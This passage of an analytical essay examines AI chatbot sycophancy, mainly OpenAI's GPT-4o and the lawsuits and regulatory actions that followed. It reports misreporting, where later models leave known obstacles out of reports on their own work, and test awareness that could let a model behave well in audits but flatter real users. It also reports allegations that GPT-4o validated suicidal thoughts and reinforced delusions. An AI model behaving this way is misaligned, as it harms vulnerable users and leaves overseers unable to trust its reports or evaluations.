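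The same card does report progress on related behaviour. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in difficult conversations about self-harm and violence, where the danger becomes clear only over several messages. It also did better in tests of whether it discourages emotional reliance among users under 18. OpenAI says it built these tests from hard cases, so the scores don't show how often the behaviour occurs in normal use. It also says that its tests and graders change over time, and that readers should generally not compare scores across cards. That makes persistence hard to judge from outside. Comparing GPT-5's 0.052 with a 2026 model's score would mean little unless OpenAI ran both models through the same test.

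OpenAI's next release gave users an overly positive picture in a different way. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), quotes the company's finding that the two GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Leaving out a failure is not necessarily flattery, but it can affect users much as false agreement does, because they are pleased with the answer and have no reason to look for a problem. As people hand more work to AI agents, such omissions may become a more serious fault than excessive praise.

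Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reviewed the system card for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newest public model, which came out in November 2026. Some measures of safeguards and harmlessness had noticeably slipped, although most remained very high. Mowshowitz suspected that the model was often right and the scoring rubric wrong. These were not measures of sycophancy, but they show that a more capable model does not automatically keep every improvement made in an earlier one, and that a worse score sometimes reflects a flaw in the test.

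The newest models are also harder to audit because they increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned that it might be in a test significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. So far the company has seen only modest effects on behaviour. OpenAI also saw more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. A model that recognises a simulated user could be candid in the audit and still flatter customers. OpenAI's A/B measurement of GPT-5 was much less exposed to this problem because the company scored a random sample of replies to real people. Only the developer has access to those conversations, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement without its cooperation.

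## What caused the later corrections: complaints, lawsuits or product plans

After April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, a less sycophantic default model, improved how ChatGPT handles people in crisis, and eventually removed GPT-4o. Users' complaints came before all three changes, but so did press investigations, warnings from staff and pressure from competitors. Lawsuits are another possible cause, though the first one against OpenAI came too late to explain GPT-5.

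### The Raine suit

On 26 August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI and Altman. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), alleges that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and urged him to hide his intentions from his family. It lists "heightened sycophancy" among five features of GPT-4o that OpenAI allegedly designed to make users psychologically dependent. The others include memory for personal details and humanlike mannerisms.

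Adam died on 11 April, 13 days before OpenAI began releasing the update it later withdrew, so that update could not have contributed to his death. If OpenAI's release notes are complete, he used the March version in his last two weeks, and the company restored that version after the public outcry.

OpenAI denies that it caused the death. In a court filing quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, it attributed the harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT and pointed out that its terms forbid asking for advice about self-harm. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also argued that ChatGPT directed him to sources of help more than 100 times and that the family quoted selectively from his chats. These arguments concern responsibility for the death, so OpenAI could win on them even if GPT-4o was sycophantic.

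### Later suits and official actions

Seven more suits followed in California in early November 2025. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*, the plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o without adequate safety measures. They wanted ChatGPT to end conversations about self-harm and alert emergency contacts. In December, the estate of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced her son's delusions before he killed her and himself.

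In October 2026, Digital Trends, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, put the number of lawsuits over GPT-4o at 13 or more. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) refers to dozens of private suits, but these concern ChatGPT in general.

Officials first asked for information. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent company, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The orders did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

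In December, 42 US state and territorial attorneys general wrote to 13 companies about what they called "sycophantic and delusional" outputs. They asked the companies to commit by 16 January 2026 to safety testing, consumer warnings and recall procedures, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). Under a recall procedure, companies could be required to make rollbacks like the one in April, which was voluntary.

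On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General (2026) alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be sycophantic so that conversations would last longer, produce more training data and sell more subscriptions. The complaint cites a *Washington Post* analysis in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". It also cites Steven Adler's examination of one deluded user's chats, in which the chatbot agreed with him in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%.

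Neither figure proves that OpenAI intended the behaviour, because many questions deserve a "yes" and the deluded user's case was extreme. In their complaints, Florida and the Raines also disagree about when the behaviour began. Florida describes sycophancy as a feature that OpenAI introduced in 2025, whereas the Raines say it was part of GPT-4o from its launch in May 2024. Florida's date better fits the account of OpenAI's employees, who blamed updates that relied too heavily on what users liked.

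Eleven days after Florida sued, a coalition of attorneys general demanded documents from OpenAI, including some about sycophancy. Méndez and Seetharaman (2026) report in *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* that the company told Reuters it took the states' concerns seriously and intended to "engage constructively".

On 14 October 2026, eight more states sued OpenAI, alleging that it designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced users' dangerous beliefs. RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026) quotes Arizona's attorney general describing "a trained tendency toward agreement that overwhelms existing safety guardrails".

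The states rely largely on consumer protection law. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) summarises the central accusation, which is that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put vulnerable people at risk. A state might therefore win by showing that OpenAI's safety claims were misleading, without proving that flattery caused a particular death. The states have not yet proved their allegations in court. According to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had introduced protections for different ages and would keep improving them.

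| Date | Legal or official action | Change to ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | A family sues Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots. | |
| April 2025 | | OpenAI withdraws the GPT-4o update. |
| 7 August 2025 | | GPT-5 becomes the default model. |
| 26 August 2025 | Adam Raine's parents sue OpenAI. | |
| September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission begins its inquiry. | OpenAI adds parental controls. |
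| October 2025 | | OpenAI improves replies to people in distress. |
| November 2025 | Seven more suits follow. | |
| December 2025 | Attorneys general write to 13 companies, and the Connecticut estate sues. | |
| 29 January 2026 | | OpenAI announces GPT-4o's retirement. |
| 13 February 2026 | | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT. |
| June 2026 | Florida sues, and a coalition of states demands documents. | |
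| October 2026 | Eight more states sue. | |

### Why GPT-5 was less sycophantic

OpenAI released GPT-5 19 days before the Raines sued, so their suit cannot explain why the model was less sycophantic. Fear of being sued is harder to rule out. By then the suit against Character.AI was nearly a year old, and the judge had allowed most of the family's claims to proceed, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports. The judge had also rejected the argument that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's output. OpenAI's lawyers could have seen that the company might face similar claims, but no published document shows that this risk affected GPT-5's training.

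There is better evidence that the April backlash led to a correction. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI mainly learned from the episode that it urgently needed tests for sycophancy. It had already begun work on such tests and decided to speed it up. The complaints therefore probably led OpenAI to make a correction sooner, though it might eventually have done so without them.

OpenAI had warnings beyond complaints about flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company pieced the problem together from its study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the April episode, and reports of troubling conversations online and in emails. In June, Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, gave colleagues a presentation on making ChatGPT safe for vulnerable users. Employees offered him help afterwards, some because of what family members or friends had been through.

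By early August, OpenAI had publicly acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency", in a statement Willison quoted on 8 August. This was before the Raine suit but after *Rolling Stone* and the *New York Times* had reported on users with delusions. Because the statement addressed what the reporters had found, press coverage is a more likely influence on it than the jokes about bad business ideas that had spread in April.

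Staff concern alone had not been enough to change the product. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, was alarmed in 2020 that vulnerable people were relying on Replika's chatbots, and later said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In April 2025, OpenAI released the update despite testers' doubts because the A/B results were good. By August, staff with similar worries could point to a public embarrassment and to people who had been harmed. The public backlash may have worked largely by strengthening the position of employees who already wanted a correction.

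The timing of OpenAI's next changes more strongly suggests that the lawsuits played a part. The Raines asked the court to compel safeguards for minors, and OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month. After the suit, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, and in October it released a model that was better at recognising distress. But Heidecke's team had been working on the problem since at least June, so the suit may only have hastened these changes or affected their order.

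Different kinds of pressure should also produce different corrections. Users complain about obvious praise, while lawsuits concern deaths and breakdowns. A company responding to both would reduce effusive praise and improve its replies in crises, but would have less reason to change how it responds to an ordinary user with a mediocre plan. The audits broadly fit this pattern, but they do not prove that pressure caused it, because crisis replies are also easier to define and grade.

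### Why OpenAI retired GPT-4o

OpenAI retired GPT-4o after many lawsuits, but its announcement mentioned neither lawsuits nor sycophancy. The company gave three reasons: its newer models now offered the warmth and creative help that GPT-4o's users had wanted, very few users still chose GPT-4o, and retiring models let the company concentrate on those most people used.

In private, company officials also cited safety as one reason for scrapping GPT-4o. People briefed on the decision told the *Wall Street Journal* that officials said in internal meetings that the model's potential for harm was difficult to contain and that they preferred to move users to safer models (Schechner, republished by To Vima).

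The public and private reasons are compatible. A company defending itself in court has a motive to leave safety out of an announcement, because plaintiffs could quote any admission that a product was dangerous. Its silence about safety is therefore weak evidence that legal risk did not matter.

Lawyers for the plaintiffs say their suits pushed OpenAI to act. They have an interest in saying so, and one of them, Jay Edelson, also complained that the company acted too slowly. The officials' private comments partly support the lawyers, but a company can worry about harming people without being sued, and the suits do not appear in the published account of the meetings.

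Low usage was a real reason to drop GPT-4o, but OpenAI had partly caused it by making even subscribers select the model from a submenu for each new chat. Competition may have reduced usage further. According to ITPro, Altman's "code red" was meant to push through GPT-5.2 after Google released Gemini 3, and OpenAI then cited the shift to GPT-5.2 as a reason to drop GPT-4o.

Ordinary model replacement could explain much of the decision to retire GPT-4o. On the same day, OpenAI also retired GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini and the two main versions of GPT-5. In May 2026 it retired o3 and GPT-4.5, again citing low use in its release notes. GPT-5 had been in ChatGPT for only about six months, while GPT-4o had been there for 21, apart from a few days in August 2025. GPT-4o lasted that long mainly because its users had campaigned to keep it.

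A calculation with invented numbers shows how little the timing reveals. Suppose OpenAI was 80% likely to retire GPT-4o by February 2026 without any legal pressure, and 95% likely to do so if legal pressure influenced it. Someone who began by thinking it equally likely that legal pressure did or did not matter should, after learning of the retirement, put the chance that it did at:

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%

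The change in OpenAI's position over the winter is slightly better evidence. In late October, Altman said that GPT-4o was harming some users but promised to keep it for paying adults, at least for the time being. Three months later, 13 days after the attorneys general's deadline, the company announced that it would remove the model. In between, OpenAI faced at least eight new lawsuits and released GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which it could offer as replacements. Either the lawsuits or the new models could have led to the decision.

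Public complaints are the least likely direct cause of GPT-4o's retirement, since by January the most vocal users wanted to keep the model. OpenAI would probably have retired it eventually as newer models replaced it. Concern about harm, including legal risk, may explain why the company did not give in to its users a second time.

### Why other companies' models improved

Newer models from Anthropic and Google also became less likely to reinforce delusions in Transluce's tests, although neither company had a public rollback like OpenAI's. OpenAI's own embarrassment would not directly explain this broader improvement, which suggests either that other developers learned from OpenAI's experience or that something affected them all.

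Anthropic already had a test for sycophancy, so it did not need the April episode to discover the problem. Any developer that trained on user feedback could easily have used OpenAI's detailed public account of what went wrong to check whether it was making the same mistake.

Legal risk is a plausible common cause. The attorneys general addressed their letter to Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI as well as OpenAI. The Miami Herald's *Florida sues Open AI, Sam Altman* also links to a report on a suit alleging that Google's Gemini coached a man towards suicide. Developers could also read the same news stories and research, and consult the same kinds of clinicians.

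General progress in AI is a less convincing explanation for the later corrections. Georgetown Law cites research suggesting that sycophancy increases with model size, so more capable models will not necessarily flatter users less. They may still be easier to correct, because they are better at detecting when a user is in danger.

The explanations predict different changes. If developers learned from OpenAI's experience, they should have added tests for everyday flattery soon after May 2025, even where nobody had threatened to sue. If they feared lawsuits, their models should have improved mainly in crises and conversations with minors, with larger improvements after late 2025. Developers could help settle the question by publishing when they introduced each test and when they began training against sycophancy.

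### How a comparison group helps

Research on an earlier controversy provides an example of stronger evidence. In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed people's gender from photographs. All three products made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The researchers sent the companies the results in December 2017, and the public learned the companies' names in February 2018.

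*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

| Company | Named by the first audit | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% |
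| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% |

The named companies improved most where the first audit had found the worst results. Their error rates for women with darker skin fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's error rate for the same group was still 31.4% in August 2018, and Kairos's was 22.5%. IBM took 66 days to release a new version, Microsoft 189 and Face++ 190. The researchers had not given the companies the test photographs, so the companies could not simply train their software to pass the test.

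Even this comparison is limited because nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017. Amazon's later overall error rate of 8.7% could be unchanged from 2017, or it could have fallen from, for example, 15%, a 6.3-point improvement similar to those of the named companies. The unnamed companies were also not a random sample. Raji and Buolamwini chose Kairos because it had publicly discussed the first audit, so it knew about the problem and may already have been responding to it.

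No comparable study exists for sycophancy. Nobody tested several companies' chatbots in their consumer apps before April 2025 and then repeated the same test afterwards. Transluce could test the older models only later, and only through the API. There was also no comparison group of developers unaffected by the publicity, because the GPT-4o episode was international news and the attorneys general later pressured 13 companies at once.

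Researchers could still run such a comparison on future models by testing ten chatbots with a private set of conversations, sending every developer its own results, and publishing the names of five chosen at random. If the named five improved more over the next six months, publicity would have had an effect beyond that of the information alone. With ten chatbots, the study could detect only a large difference, and the researchers would have to decide in advance what to do if one of the unnamed five proved dangerous.
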